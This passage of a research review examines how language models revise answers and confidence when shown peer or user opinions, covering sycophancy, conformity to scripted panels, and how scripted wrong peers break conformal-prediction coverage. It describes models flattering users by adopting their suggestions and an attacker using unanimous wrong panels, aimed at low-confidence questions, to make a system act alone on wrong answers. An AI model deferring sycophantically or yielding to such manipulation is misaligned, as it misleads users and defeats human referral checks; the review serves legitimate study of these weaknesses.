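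The most informative control attributed the first answer to another model of similar size and unknown accuracy. The change rate was then 31.3% with the answer hidden and 33.2% with it visible, so seeing the answer no longer made the model less likely to change it. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model favours an answer because the answer is its own. This fits the finding by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense that chat models are more confident in answers that appear as their own output. However, Kumaran and colleagues report only changes of answer for this control, which does not directly show that the rise in confidence disappears too. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) studies the same kind of self-influence over longer conversations, using follow-up questions that ask for elaboration without agreeing or disagreeing.

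The asymmetry between opposing and agreeing advice also appears outside questions about latitudes. A regression with separate weights for opposing and agreeing advice, fitted to Gemma's responses on four-option factual questions, also predicted Gemma's confidence and changes of answer on school mathematics.

These second-round figures compare the model with an ideal reasoner that believes the prompt, so they don't measure calibration. The prompt misstated the adviser's accuracy, because an adviser that contradicts every first answer is right only when the model was wrong, which for Gemma 3 12B is about 24% of the time. If the prompt gives the adviser's accuracy as 80%, an ideal reasoner cuts its confidence from 75% to 43%, although about three-quarters of the first answers are right. A model that ignored the adviser would have been better calibrated. The experiment shows how a model weighs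 a stated reliability, but computing the model's second-round calibration would tell us little.

### Planting the first estimate

In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar wrote the model's first estimate for it, whereas Kumaran and colleagues let the model form its own. The first message asks how likely a claim, such as "Bats are blind", is to be true, and Dhayalkar fills in the model's reply with a percentage, say 65%. The next message reports another participant's estimate, say 20%, and asks for an updated figure. In the control, "Please reconsider your estimate" replaces the participant's message.

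The planted estimate and the peer's estimate each took seven values from 5% to 95%, and every combination was tested on 45 claims. Of these claims, 15 were true, 15 were false but widely believed, and 15 were unsettled. With four wordings of the peer's message and the control, this gave 9,135 measurements for each of eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Dhayalkar recorded each model's expected stated confidence, which is the average of the numbers it might write, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a model with a 60% chance of writing 70 and a 40% chance of writing 80 has an expected stated confidence of 74. This measure avoids the noise of sampling a single reply.

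The size of an update is the fraction of the distance to the peer that the model travels. If *x* is the planted estimate, *y* the peer's and *x′* the updated one,

$$\lambda = \frac{x'-x}{y-x}$$

λ measures how far a model moves toward a peer's estimate, as a fraction of the gap between their estimates. A model that moves from 65% to 50% after seeing a peer's estimate of 20% has covered 15 of 45 points, so λ is 0.33. Simple averaging keeps λ between 0 and 1, but the models' new estimates often fell outside the range between the two earlier ones. This happened in 22% of exchanges for Qwen2.5-3B and 68% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the other six models fell between these rates. When the two earlier estimates differed by at least 30 points, the models moved away from the peer's estimate in 5% to 24% of exchanges.

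Dhayalkar rightly treats these results as a failure of the averaging models used in network theory, but they are not necessarily failures of reasoning. If the peer is independent and calibrated and the prior is even, two estimates on the same side of 50% should combine into one more extreme than either. That applies to 18 of the 49 combinations in this grid, so an ideal reasoner would land outside the range between the two estimates 37% of the time. Moving away from the peer's estimate can also be right, since a reasoner at 95% that hears 65% should rise to 97%. But such a move is right in at most two of the 28 combinations used for λ, which is too few to explain a rate of 24%.

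Models also shifted their estimates when the prompt only asked them to reconsider. If we count only the escapes that went against this shift, Llama-3.1-8B's rate falls from 41% to 4%, and only Qwen2.5-0.5B stays above 13%. This count may miss some peer influence, because a peer could also push a model in the direction it was already shifting. Even so, much of the apparent effect of peers could come from asking the model again.

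To measure drift in the exchanges themselves, Dhayalkar had a model revise each of two estimates in response to the other and compared their average before and after. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose by 19 points on true claims and fell by 9 on false ones. The model may have been using what it learned in training to correct planted estimates it would not have given itself, such as 65% for "Bats are blind". With Qwen2.5-0.5B, the average rose by 23 points on true claims and 25 on false ones, so this model seems to raise the estimate whatever the claim.

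The adviser's estimate is worded in four ways. One is a plain "My estimate is 20%", another presents the same number as certain, and a third presents it as the guess of someone who "seemed quite unsure". The fourth is long but neutral, to separate the effect of length from the effect of expressed confidence. Dhayalkar reports that wording significantly changed λ for most models and that length did not explain the change.

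The effect grew over repeated exchanges. In simulations, 10,000 agents updated their estimates for 30 rounds in the way the models had been measured to, on one true claim, two false ones and one unsettled one. With the network and starting estimates held fixed, the choice of wording moved the final average by 12 to 43 points, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average estimate ended at 76% with the plain wording, 73% with the long, 49% with the doubtful and 48% with the certain, so a confident tone did not simply strengthen the effect of a plain message.

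These averages mix true and false claims, so they do not show whether any wording improved calibration, which the experiment did not measure. The closest evidence comes from groups of 12 real agents that exchanged estimates for eight rounds. On the two false claims, the average final estimate was 73% for groups of Qwen2.5-7B, 79% for Gemma-3-4B and 14% for Llama-3.1-8B. Other models' estimates can evidently leave a group confident in a false claim, but this depends heavily on the model.

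### When the adviser is the user

*Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani, 2024) reports an early experiment in which the suggestion came from the user: "I think the answer is x, but I'm curious to hear your thoughts". Some prompts added that the user was about 20% or about 80% sure. The model answered 3,900 benchmark questions and forecast the outcomes of 800 unfinished conversations, such as whether a negotiation would end in a deal.

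Wrong suggestions without a stated confidence cut forecasting accuracy by 45 points for Llama-3.1-8B and by 21 for Qwen2-72B. On the benchmark items, the three models tested lost 7 to 20 points. When the user did state a confidence, its level hardly affected the loss. Qwen2-72B lost 20.2 points in forecasting when the user was 80% sure and 17.4 when the user was 20% sure, and the difference between the two levels was no more than 3 points for any model on either task. On a yes-or-no question, a user who is 20% sure of "yes" is 80% sure of "no", so an ideal reasoner that trusts the figure would move away from the suggestion.

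Sicilia and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty by its 1–10 rating or its output probability. They used Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter curve to a small set of questions with known answers, to convert each measure into a probability that the model was right. They then compared Brier scores with and without a suggestion. In forecasting, the scores improved with a suggestion whether the users were always wrong, always right or in between. Sicilia and colleagues conclude that uncertainty estimates are robust to suggestions.

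This is too generous. When confidence was measured by output probability, the Brier score improved by 0.10 when users were always wrong and by 0.13 when they were always right, but by only 0.02 to 0.04 when they were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. This is probably because consistent suggestions push the model's accuracy toward 0% or 100%. If wrong suggestions lower accuracy from 50% to 10%, the uncertainty term of the Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.09, and a fitted curve can then improve the score by lowering every confidence.

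The Brier skill score removes this advantage by comparing the confidence estimates with a constant equal to average accuracy. On the benchmark items, the Brier score improved most, by 0.10, when users were always right, but the skill score in that condition was only 2%, meaning the confidence estimates were barely better than the constant.

The user's stated confidence also had a small effect on the estimates. When users were calibrated, suggestions made with 80% confidence improved the forecasting Brier score by about 0.01, and those made with 20% confidence worsened it by 0.007 to 0.019. When users were right half the time at either confidence level, the score changed by 0.006 or less. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from how often the users were right rather than from the confidence they stated.

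Sicilia and colleagues then let the fitted curve vary with whether the user gave a suggestion and how confident the user was, a method they call SyRoUP. With calibrated users, this raised the skill score for output probability in forecasting from −0.6% to 5.0%, because the users' stated confidence contained information about whether the answer was right that the model's own confidence did not reflect. The method brought no consistent gain with uncalibrated users.

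Unlike a peer, a user sets the task, so a model may take the user's suggestion as a hint about the answer they want. The user may also know things about the situation that another model cannot. In addition, developers train chat models on human ratings of their responses, which can reward agreement with the person asking.

*BASIL* (2025) separates these influences by attributing an opinion either to a third party or to the user and comparing how far the model's stated beliefs move. The shift for the third party is a baseline for treating the opinion as evidence, and any further shift for the user comes from who holds it. The peer experiments above do not separate the two influences completely, because both experiments deliver the adviser's message in the user's turn.

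Later work has also tried to produce the effect through training. Despite its title, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that ECE rose by only 0.006 after two epochs of training towards sycophancy, a change that was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). Researchers separately dispute whether sycophancy also explains why models give too much weight to peers that disagree with them.

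### What a single adviser leaves out

With one adviser, experimenters can vary the adviser's stated reliability, or the direction or wording of its advice, while holding everything else fixed. This lets them identify specific errors, such as Gemma's tendency to defer to advisers less reliable than itself. But the factors they hold fixed also affect calibration.

Real models often make the same mistakes, as Kohli's judges did, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent advisers. The models tested by Kumaran and colleagues gave agreeing advice roughly the weight it would deserve from an independent adviser. Giving that much weight to a peer that shares the model's mistakes would make the model overconfident, and the user would have no sign of this when the two agree.

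The advisers also give no reasons, so the model has no argument to check. Experiments with a single adviser can't show how a model combines several opinions. A model that overreacts to one dissenter might overreact six times as much to six, or it might respond to six who all agree hardly more than it does to one.

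## Experiments with a scripted panel that votes

The effect of a panel grows much more slowly than its size. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of six recent models, including Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, with one to ten scripted participants. On the type of question where the models were easiest to sway, one participant shifted the models' answers towards the participants' choice by an average of 22 percentage points, and ten shifted them by 49. Nearly all of the increase came with the first five participants. These figures measure changes in the models' answers, not in their confidence.

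Four other studies from 2026 showed models a panel of peers and also recorded some form of confidence. Three of them share an author, Yibo Hu, and used the same four small open-weight models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. So their results are not independent confirmations of each other.

### Six votes and a rating out of ten

Qu and colleagues drew their 2,500 questions from seven datasets covering logic and spatial puzzles, school science, professional subjects and popular misconceptions. Each model answered alone, rated its confidence from 1 ("essentially guessing") to 10 ("virtually certain"), and then read six one-line votes from scripted peers, who gave no reasons. In a mixed panel, three peers chose the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one. In the unanimous panels, all six chose the right answer or all six chose the same wrong one.

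| | Harmful revision, mixed panel | Harmful revision, all wrong | Beneficial revision, mixed panel | Beneficial revision, all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Compared with the mixed panel, a unanimous wrong panel raised harmful revisions by 47 points, while a unanimous right panel raised beneficial revisions by 19. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct.

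Two features of the design exaggerate this difference. The mixed panel already favours the right answer by three votes to one, so an all-wrong panel is a much bigger change from it than an all-right panel. And, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge, harmful revisions can only happen on questions the model first got right, which are probably easier than the others. Using only the questions it first got wrong gives a fairer comparison: 52.7% of answers moved to the right option when all six peers chose it, and 56.8% moved to a wrong option when all six chose that one. The models seem to have followed a unanimous panel about equally often whether it was right or wrong.

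Unanimous panels changed many more answers than mixed ones, but they did not make the models more confident in their new answers. After a harmful revision, the average confidence rating fell by 0.39 points with a mixed panel and by 0.46 with an all-wrong panel. After a beneficial revision, it fell by 0.22 with a mixed panel and by 0.45 with an all-right panel. With unanimous panels, the average drop was therefore almost the same whether the model had been misled or corrected, so the change in confidence would not help a user tell the two apart. Individual models varied, however. Mistral's rating fell by 0.97 after harmful revisions under a unanimous panel, whereas Llama's rose by 0.03.

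In a second test, Qu and colleagues varied how many of the six peers gave an answer. Half of those answers were right and half were wrong. The other peers gave replies such as "I am not sure about this one".

| Peers who commit to an answer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed | 25.3% | 31.2% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| Average change in rating | −2.93 | −0.90 | −0.54 | −0.33 |

Six doubtful peers changed the fewest answers but lowered confidence the most. This may be reasonable, because a question that none of the peers can answer is probably hard. If the models were overconfident at first, the drop could also have brought their confidence closer to their accuracy, but the 1–10 ratings can't show whether it did.

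Authority labels had a smaller effect. When one peer in a mixed panel had a title such as "team leader", harmful revisions rose from 15.6% to 20.6%, and the drop in confidence after those revisions grew from 0.39 to 0.45 points. When Qu and colleagues raised the number of titled peers from one to five, revisions towards the titled peers' answer rose by about 30 points. However, the untitled peers always chose the opposite answer, so each new title also switched a vote to the titled peers' answer, and the test can't separate the two effects.

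When the model's first answer was right and the titled peers supported it, its confidence rating fell by 0.59 points with one titled peer and by 0.04 with five. When they supported a wrong answer instead, the rating fell by 0.27 with one and 0.54 with five. The ratings changed sensibly with the balance of votes, but even five titled peers out of six did not make the models more confident in a right answer. Some ratings may have been too close to 10 to rise.

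Qu and colleagues also tried two prompts that might help models resist bad advice, but both mainly made the models less likely to change their answers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut harmful revisions from 63.9% to 36.5% when the whole panel was wrong, but it also cut beneficial revisions from 52.7% to 32.5% when the whole panel was right. Asking the model to reflect after its second answer cut harmful and beneficial revisions to 41.2% and 33.4%, respectively.

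The shift is clearer in output probabilities than in the ratings. Hu and Qu found that before a harmful revision, models gave the right answer a mean probability of 0.90 and the wrong answer they later chose 0.06. After the revision, they gave that wrong answer 0.92, so they were about as confident in it as they had been in the right one.

### A promise about coverage

A shift like this also undermines a common statistical safeguard. Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a promised rate, such as 90%. It works in three steps:

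1. The developer gives the model questions with known answers and records the probability it assigns to the right option each time.
2. The developer finds the threshold that 90% of those probabilities reach.
3. For a new question, the system keeps every option whose probability reaches the threshold.

With a threshold of 0.20, the set for the planet question is Jupiter and Saturn, because the model gives Jupiter 0.70, Saturn 0.23 and the other two options about 0.03 each. The coverage is the percentage of sets that contain the right answer, and it should be about 90% over many new questions.

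The coverage guarantee holds even if the model is miscalibrated, because an overconfident model ends up with a lower threshold. But it requires exchangeability, which roughly means that new cases come from the same process as the cases used to set the threshold. The guarantee also holds only on average, so coverage can be lower on some kinds of question.

Now suppose six peers choose Saturn, and the model's probabilities move to 0.88 for Saturn and 0.10 for Jupiter. The set shrinks to Saturn alone, which makes the model look more certain but excludes the right answer. The question is the same, but the threshold came from answers given without peers.

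Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, measured how peers' votes change coverage. They set thresholds from four models' solo answers to science questions and questions about popular misconceptions, then added six scripted votes. For each seed, they tested the same questions with three different sets of peer messages. With a 90% target, coverage was 90.0% without peers and 73.9% with unanimous wrong peers. With a 95% target, unanimous wrong peers lowered it to 86.4%. In a larger test with six models and seven types of task, coverage fell to 69.8% with a 90% target. Mixed panels and unanimous right panels raised coverage to about 94%.

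The four models shared a threshold of only 0.0004, so the right answer dropped out of the set only when its probability fell below that. The threshold was this low because three of the models, even without peers, gave the right option a probability below 0.001 on 12% to 21% of the questions. Reaching 90% coverage therefore required including options to which the models gave almost no probability. The loss of coverage therefore comes from models that became almost certain of another answer, rather than from small changes in probabilities near 50%.

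When each model had its own threshold, coverage under unanimous wrong peers was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 72% for Llama, 74% for Mistral and 90% for Gemma. Confidence without peers did not predict which models would maintain their coverage. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma gave the right answer similar average probabilities when alone (0.77 and 0.75), but the peers lowered it by 0.75 for Qwen and only 0.15 for Gemma. Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model, was the most confident without peers, and its coverage fell to 63%. The rate at which models changed their answers under pressure matched their coverage ranking better than confidence did, but the comparison includes only six models.

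Average coverage can also hide much worse results on some questions. Hu and Su combined the four models by averaging their probabilities, and the combined system's coverage fell from 90% to 76%. On the tenth of questions whose right answers had only just cleared the threshold, it fell from 87% to 47%. An attacker could look for vulnerable questions by targeting only the tenth on which the system reports the least confidence. Coverage on that tenth fell from 92% to 52%, while overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%. Hu and Su point out that an attacker can choose these questions without knowing the answers. However, the scripted peers always chose an option that the experimenters knew to be wrong, and a real attacker without the answers would sometimes push the model towards the right one.

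The change matters most if a system uses the size of the set to decide whether to ask a person for help. Hu and Su tested a published rule under which the system acts alone when the set has one answer and otherwise refers the question to a person. On 12% of the questions where the peers had changed the combined system's answer from right to wrong, the set contained only the wrong answer, so the system would have acted on it. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 71%.

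Hu and Su tested several repairs:

- **Reweighting the calibration questions.** This standard correction gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. It changes nothing here, because the peers alter the model's probabilities and leave the questions as they were.
- **A separate threshold for each model.** Three of the four models still fell well short of 90%.
- **A stricter promise.** With separate thresholds and a 95% promise, coverage was 88% to 92%. The sets also become larger, so the system acts alone less often.
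- **Calibration under the same peer pressure.** This restored coverage to 90.0%. But the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options, and the system acted alone on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% when it had no peers and the original threshold.

The last repair also requires the developer to know in advance which questions will come with misleading messages from peers, and a developer who knew that could remove those messages instead.

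The coverage result also bears on calibration, because it shows that the relationship between output probability and correctness changed after the models read the votes. Any correction fitted to answers the models gave alone, such as temperature scaling, depends on that relationship and could fail for the same reason.

### Telling a harmful revision from a beneficial one

A system could avoid the harm if it could undo bad revisions and keep good ones. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, argues that this is no easier than knowing whether the first answer was right. When a question has only one right answer, changing the first answer is harmful exactly when that answer was right, so signals that can't show whether it was right can't identify harmful revisions either.

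This part of the argument is true by definition. But Hu labels all other revisions as beneficial, even a change from one wrong answer to another, which is slightly too generous. Such changes were common in the experiment by Qu and colleagues when all the peers were wrong.

How well a filter could work depends on how well its signal separates right first answers from wrong ones. Hu tested stated confidence, output probabilities and the models' internal activations as signals, using 200 multiple-choice questions for each combination of model and dataset. Across six model families, the best signal's AUROC, which measures discrimination rather than calibration, ranged from 0.64 (Mistral-7B on popular misconceptions) to 0.89 (Qwen2.5-7B on science questions).

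Larger models had the same limit. Qwen2.5-72B had an AUROC of 0.81 on the science questions and 0.67 on the misconceptions. On a set of hard mathematics problems with free-form answers, the two models tested scored 0.58 and 0.62. Combining several signals did not help, and neither did the models' explanations for their revisions. Hu trained a classifier on 452 such explanations to predict which revisions were harmful, and its AUROC was 0.46, about the same as guessing.

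Filters with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.89 vary widely in usefulness. Hu models a filter's scores for harmful and beneficial revisions as two bell curves of equal width. In that model, a filter with an AUROC of 0.64 at its best setting stops 60% of harmful revisions and 40% of beneficial ones. With an AUROC of 0.89, it stops 81% of harmful revisions and 19% of beneficial ones. The title's "no brake" describes the first filter better than the second.

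The limit also depends on how Hu built the panels. The panels always disagreed with the model's first answer, so their disagreement gave no evidence about whether that answer was right, and the filter could use only the model's self-knowledge. Disagreement from a real peer is informative. In the earlier example, a model that is right 70% of the time is right only 37% of the time when a peer with 80% accuracy disagrees. A filter that used the peers' past accuracy could therefore do better than one that relied only on the model's self-knowledge. Hu allows for this, arguing that a system needs independent information, such as retrieved evidence or an outside verifier.

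### Steering the model from inside

Hu also tried to filter out harmful revisions by steering the models, which means changing their activations, the numbers that pass between their layers. Hu took the average difference between a model's activations when it is right and when it is wrong, then added or subtracted multiples of this difference while the model gave its second answer. If steering could work as a filter, some amount of it should reduce harmful revisions much more than beneficial ones.

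In Llama-3.1-8B, moderate steering changed the two rates by amounts that differed by less than 1 point. Hu had decided in advance to treat differences below 5 points as equivalent, so the result passed the test. But neither rate changed by more than 1.3 points, and such small changes provide little evidence about selectivity. A second method of finding the direction gave a similar result.

Stronger steering did reduce harmful revisions more than beneficial ones in Qwen2.5-3B. At the strongest setting, harmful revisions fell by 63 percentage points from 96%, and beneficial ones fell by 30 points from 98%. In Hu's bell-curve model, these reductions match those of a filter with an AUROC of about 0.73. Hu rejects steering as a practical way to prevent harmful revisions because it also prevents so many beneficial ones. Llama showed no comparable effect. The Qwen result is within the limit set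 by self-knowledge, but it is an exception to the claim that harmful and beneficial revisions increase and decrease together.

### Groups that start mostly wrong

Hu then replaced the scripted panel with groups of 6 to 24 live models, most of them copies of the same one. Each model answered alone and then revised its answer three times after seeing how many others had chosen each option. On the misconception questions, groups that started mostly right reached the right consensus 71% to 100% of the time, depending on the run, while groups that started mostly wrong reached it 0% to 32% of the time. On the science questions, the ranges were 94% to 100% for groups that started mostly right and 0% to 36% for groups that started mostly wrong.

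A simple calculation predicts where the outcome changes. Let *p* be the share of models that start with the right answer, and let μ be the share of the wrong models that choose the most popular wrong answer. Let *r* be the average confidence of the wrong models divided by that of the right ones. If models move to the option with the most support, weighted by confidence, the right answer wins when

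$$p > \mu r\,(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{\mu r}{1+\mu r}$$

Hu measured μ at about 0.61 and *r* at about 0.95, which puts the turning point at 0.37. It is below one half because the wrong models are split between several options. With this turning point, a group of twelve should reach the right answer if five members start with it, and the wrong one if only four do. This prediction matches the live groups fairly well. However, hiding the models' confidence from each other made no difference to the outcome, so *r* may not affect the outcome as it does in the formula.

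A vote on the first answers, without discussion, would turn at nearly the same point (0.38, with *r* set to 1). The lock-in therefore doesn't show that discussion produced more wrong outcomes than voting would have. But discussion does remove visible disagreement, which can warn a user. If four models start right and eight start wrong, the user can see that the group is divided, but not once all twelve agree. Hu calls the result a confident, wrong consensus but reports no ECE or Brier score for the groups, so the size of the effect on calibration is unknown.

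Enlarging the groups from 6 to 24 did not help, and neither did mixing models. Groups of three different models got 60% to 66% of the misconception questions right, while their best member alone got 71% to 77%. When a minority started with the right answer, the majority outvoted it in 71% to 100% of cases, though each run had only about 5 to 21 such questions.

Hu also simulated how a filter would affect groups where at least four-fifths of the members started wrong. Without a filter, all of these groups locked into a wrong answer. The share fell to 98% with a filter that matched the worst self-knowledge Hu measured (an AUROC of 0.64), and to 41% with one that matched the best (0.89). Lowering it to 5% would require an AUROC of about 0.96.

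Disagreement among the peers helped more reliably. In Hu's experiments with scripted panels, a unanimous wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a mixed one. In the study by Qu and colleagues, which used different panels and more types of question, the ratio was 4. Hu recommends choosing peers that make different mistakes. The scripted comparison shows why that would be useful but not how to find such peers, and Kohli's results suggest that using models from different developers is not enough.

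### Real peers and scripted peers

Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Parrots*, compared scripted peers with real ones on the same questions. They tested ten recent models that can read images, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 2,000 computer-generated pictures of things like gears, folded paper and stacked blocks. Because a program drew each picture, it could also compute the right answer exactly. Each model gave an answer, a justification of a few sentences and a confidence from 0 to 1. It then answered again under three conditions:

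- With **real peers**, it saw replies that three models had actually given.
- With **scripted peers**, it saw three identical replies that contradicted its first answer. They gave the right answer if the model had been wrong, and a plausible wrong answer if it had been right.
- In the **re-asking control**, it saw no peers and was simply told, "Please give your final answer in the same format."

The peers gave justifications as well as answers, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of votes. Its advantage is that it includes a control without peers. The table shows the percentage of right first answers that became wrong, and the adjusted columns subtract the control's rate.

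| | No peers | Real peers | Real peers, adjusted | Scripted peers | Scripted peers, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.8 | 12.6 | −0.2 | 24.8 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.8 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 10.0 | 13.9 | 3.9 | 62.3 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.0 | 19.7 | 14.8 | 66.3 | 61.3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol lost one right answer in eight when it saw real peers, but it lost just as many in the control, where it saw none, so the losses can't be attributed to the peers. The adjusted harm from real peers was statistically indistinguishable from zero for five of the ten models, while scripted peers did significant harm to all ten.

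After adjustment, real peers also corrected 9% to 35% of wrong first answers. Scripted peers corrected 72% to 95%, which shows how readily even recent models follow three identical replies.

A study without a re-asking control can therefore report an effect where there is none. It can also rank models wrongly, because some models change far more answers than others even when nobody has disagreed with them. In the debates that Hao and colleagues studied, 55% of the answers that changed after a model saw its peers' votes also changed when it reconsidered alone. Re-asking distorts large effects less, as GPT-5.6 Luna's rate under scripted peers only falls from 66% to 61% after adjustment. The study by Qu and colleagues has no plain re-asking control. Their comparison between panels removes some of the effect of being asked twice, but the revision rates for each panel still include it.

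### What happened to calibration

Jawaid and colleagues measured confidence and found that it barely changed. Across ten models and three conditions, the largest change in average confidence was 0.079, and 24 of the 30 changes were below 0.03. GPT-5.6 Luna's average confidence rose by 0.033 with scripted peers, even though the peers led it to abandon two-thirds of its right answers. Two models left out so many confidence values that their averages are less reliable, but the three models below reported nearly all of theirs.

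The study doesn't report a calibration score, but its figures can be used to estimate the gap between average confidence and accuracy. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna gave 662 answers in the control, where 4.97% of initially right answers became wrong and 4.19% of initially wrong answers became right. These percentages match 8 of 161 right answers and 21 of 501 wrong ones, so 174 of the 662 final answers were right, or 26%. The same method gives the other accuracies in this table, to within a few points.

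| | No peers: accuracy / confidence | Real peers: accuracy / confidence | Scripted peers: accuracy / confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26% / 92% | 47% / 91% | 77% / 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26% / 96% | 42% / 95% | 81% / 96% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54% / 74% | 57% / 78% | 83% / 74% |

Both GPT models appear to have become about 20 points less overconfident with real peers because they got more answers right, while their confidence did not fall. For Claude Opus 5, accuracy and confidence rose together, so the gap between them stayed at about 20 points. These gaps are averages, so they do not show whether the models became better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

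The scripted peers seem to have helped the GPT models even more, but this result comes from the experiment's design. The peers were right whenever the model had been wrong, and these two models had been wrong about three-quarters of the time. If the experimenters had made every panel wrong, following it as readily would have sharply lowered the models' accuracy and made them more overconfident. The effect of a scripted panel on calibration therefore depends on how often the experimenter makes it right.

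Real panels are wrong less often than the scripted ones, so a model that is easy to mislead in the experiment could still become more accurate among real peers. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time. If a model saw 100 unanimous panels with that accuracy and followed them at the rates that Qu and colleagues measured, its harmful revision rate would be 62.9% and its beneficial revision rate 51.5%. Nine of the panels would be wrong, and even if the model's first answer was right in all nine cases, it would lose fewer than six right answers. It would gain as many back if its first answer was wrong in just 11 of the other 91 cases.

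This calculation does not apply if someone controls what the peers say. An attacker can make every panel unanimous and wrong, as the experimenters did, so the scripted results are a fair guide to the damage such an attack would do.

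## Experiments that show or hide one peer signal

To learn which part of a peer's message affects calibration, the experimenter has to keep the peers' votes fixed, which a scripted panel allows, and add or remove their confidence and reasoning. A complete experiment would use the same questions in four versions of the second round: votes alone, votes with confidence, votes with reasoning, and votes with both. It would also need a re-asking control. The differences in ECE and AUROC would show how each signal affects calibration, and whether a peer's confidence still matters once the model can read the peer's reasons.

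A short search found no study that crosses the two signals in this way and measures calibration in the second round. Several experiments add or remove one signal, but most record only accuracy or changes of answer.

### Debates with hidden and visible confidence

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) provides the cleanest test of confidence alone. It used logic puzzles in which each character is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. Three different models each assigned a role to every character and rated their confidence in each assignment. They then debated the characters one at a time and could revise their answers after each discussion. A vote on each character decided the final answer. The standard condition hid the models' ratings from each other, and one variant showed them.

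In a regression on 745 observations, visible confidence raised the share of correctly identified roles by 2.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7. The 95% interval runs from about −1 to +6 points, which rules out a large effect on accuracy but not a gain of a few points. A measure of agreement among the models during the debate rose by 0.025, with a standard error of 0.015. Neither increase is statistically significant. Wu and colleagues did not measure whether the final confidence matched accuracy.

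The ratings were also unlikely to help much in their standard team. The team combined a strong, a medium and a weak model, but all three had fallen in the middle band for average confidence when working alone. The ratings therefore gave little information about which model to trust overall, although they may still have varied usefully from one character to the next.

Hu also found that hiding the models' confidence from each other did not change the outcome in the groups that locked into a consensus. Those models saw only how many others had chosen each option, whereas the models in the logic puzzles also read arguments. So showing confidence made no measurable difference with or without reasoning alongside it. Neither experiment shows whether the models ignored the confidence scores or used scores that contained no information.

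A null result for accuracy also doesn't rule out an effect on calibration. If two models agree on an answer and see each other's confidence, both will probably keep the answer. Accuracy then stays the same, but each model's own confidence may still rise too much or too little.

### Scores with an instruction to use them

*Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025) found clear gains from sharing confidence. The study paired GPT-4o-mini with either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4, an open-weight Microsoft model. Each model first answered alone, then the two took turns for two more rounds, reading all earlier arguments, answers and scores.

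Lin and Hooi displayed either the model's stated confidence from 0 to 100 or a score based on output probability. To compute the probability score, they multiplied the probabilities of the answer's *n* tokens and took the *n*th root, so that a long answer would not score lower merely for its length. They showed these scores raw or after a correction fitted to answers the models had given alone on separate questions. The corrections were Platt scaling, temperature scaling (for output probability only) and histogram binning, which replaces each score with the share of right answers in its bin. Histogram binning was unstable, and Platt scaling usually worked best.

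The table gives the percentage accuracy of each pair's final answers. "Corrected" means after Platt scaling. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, BIGGSM tests long calculations, and MATH contains competition problems.

| | No confidence | Stated, raw | Stated, corrected | Output probability, raw | Output probability, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, with Llama | 78.3 | 82.9 | 83.1 | 80.4 | 83.3 |
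| MMLU, with Phi | 80.5 | 82.9 | 83.4 | 80.1 | 83.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, with Llama | 73.0 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 74.8 | 76.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, with Phi | 73.8 | 76.0 | 78.1 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| MATH, with Llama | 69.3 | 73.0 | 72.5 | 71.9 | 71.1 |
| MATH, with Phi | 75.5 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 78.5 |
| BIGGSM, with Llama | 62.1 | 60.8 | 65.5 | 62.7 | 63.2 |
| BIGGSM, with Phi | 69.3 | 70.8 | 73.0 | 69.4 | 74.7 |

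In every row, debate with corrected stated confidence scored 3 to 5 points higher than debate without confidence. But only the prompt with scores told the models to "PAY SPECIAL ATTENTION" to them and to evaluate an answer further if its score was low. This instruction may improve results by making the models check more carefully, whatever the scores are. Running the same prompt with shuffled scores would have separated the effect of the instruction from the effect of the scores.

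The rule for choosing the final answer also differed. When the two models disagreed, the answer was chosen by coin toss without confidence and by the higher score with it. On MMLU with Llama, the average accuracy of the two models' own final answers rose from 78.3% to 82.4% with corrected output probability, so only about 1 point of the 5-point gain came from choosing between them. The rest came from better answers during the debate.

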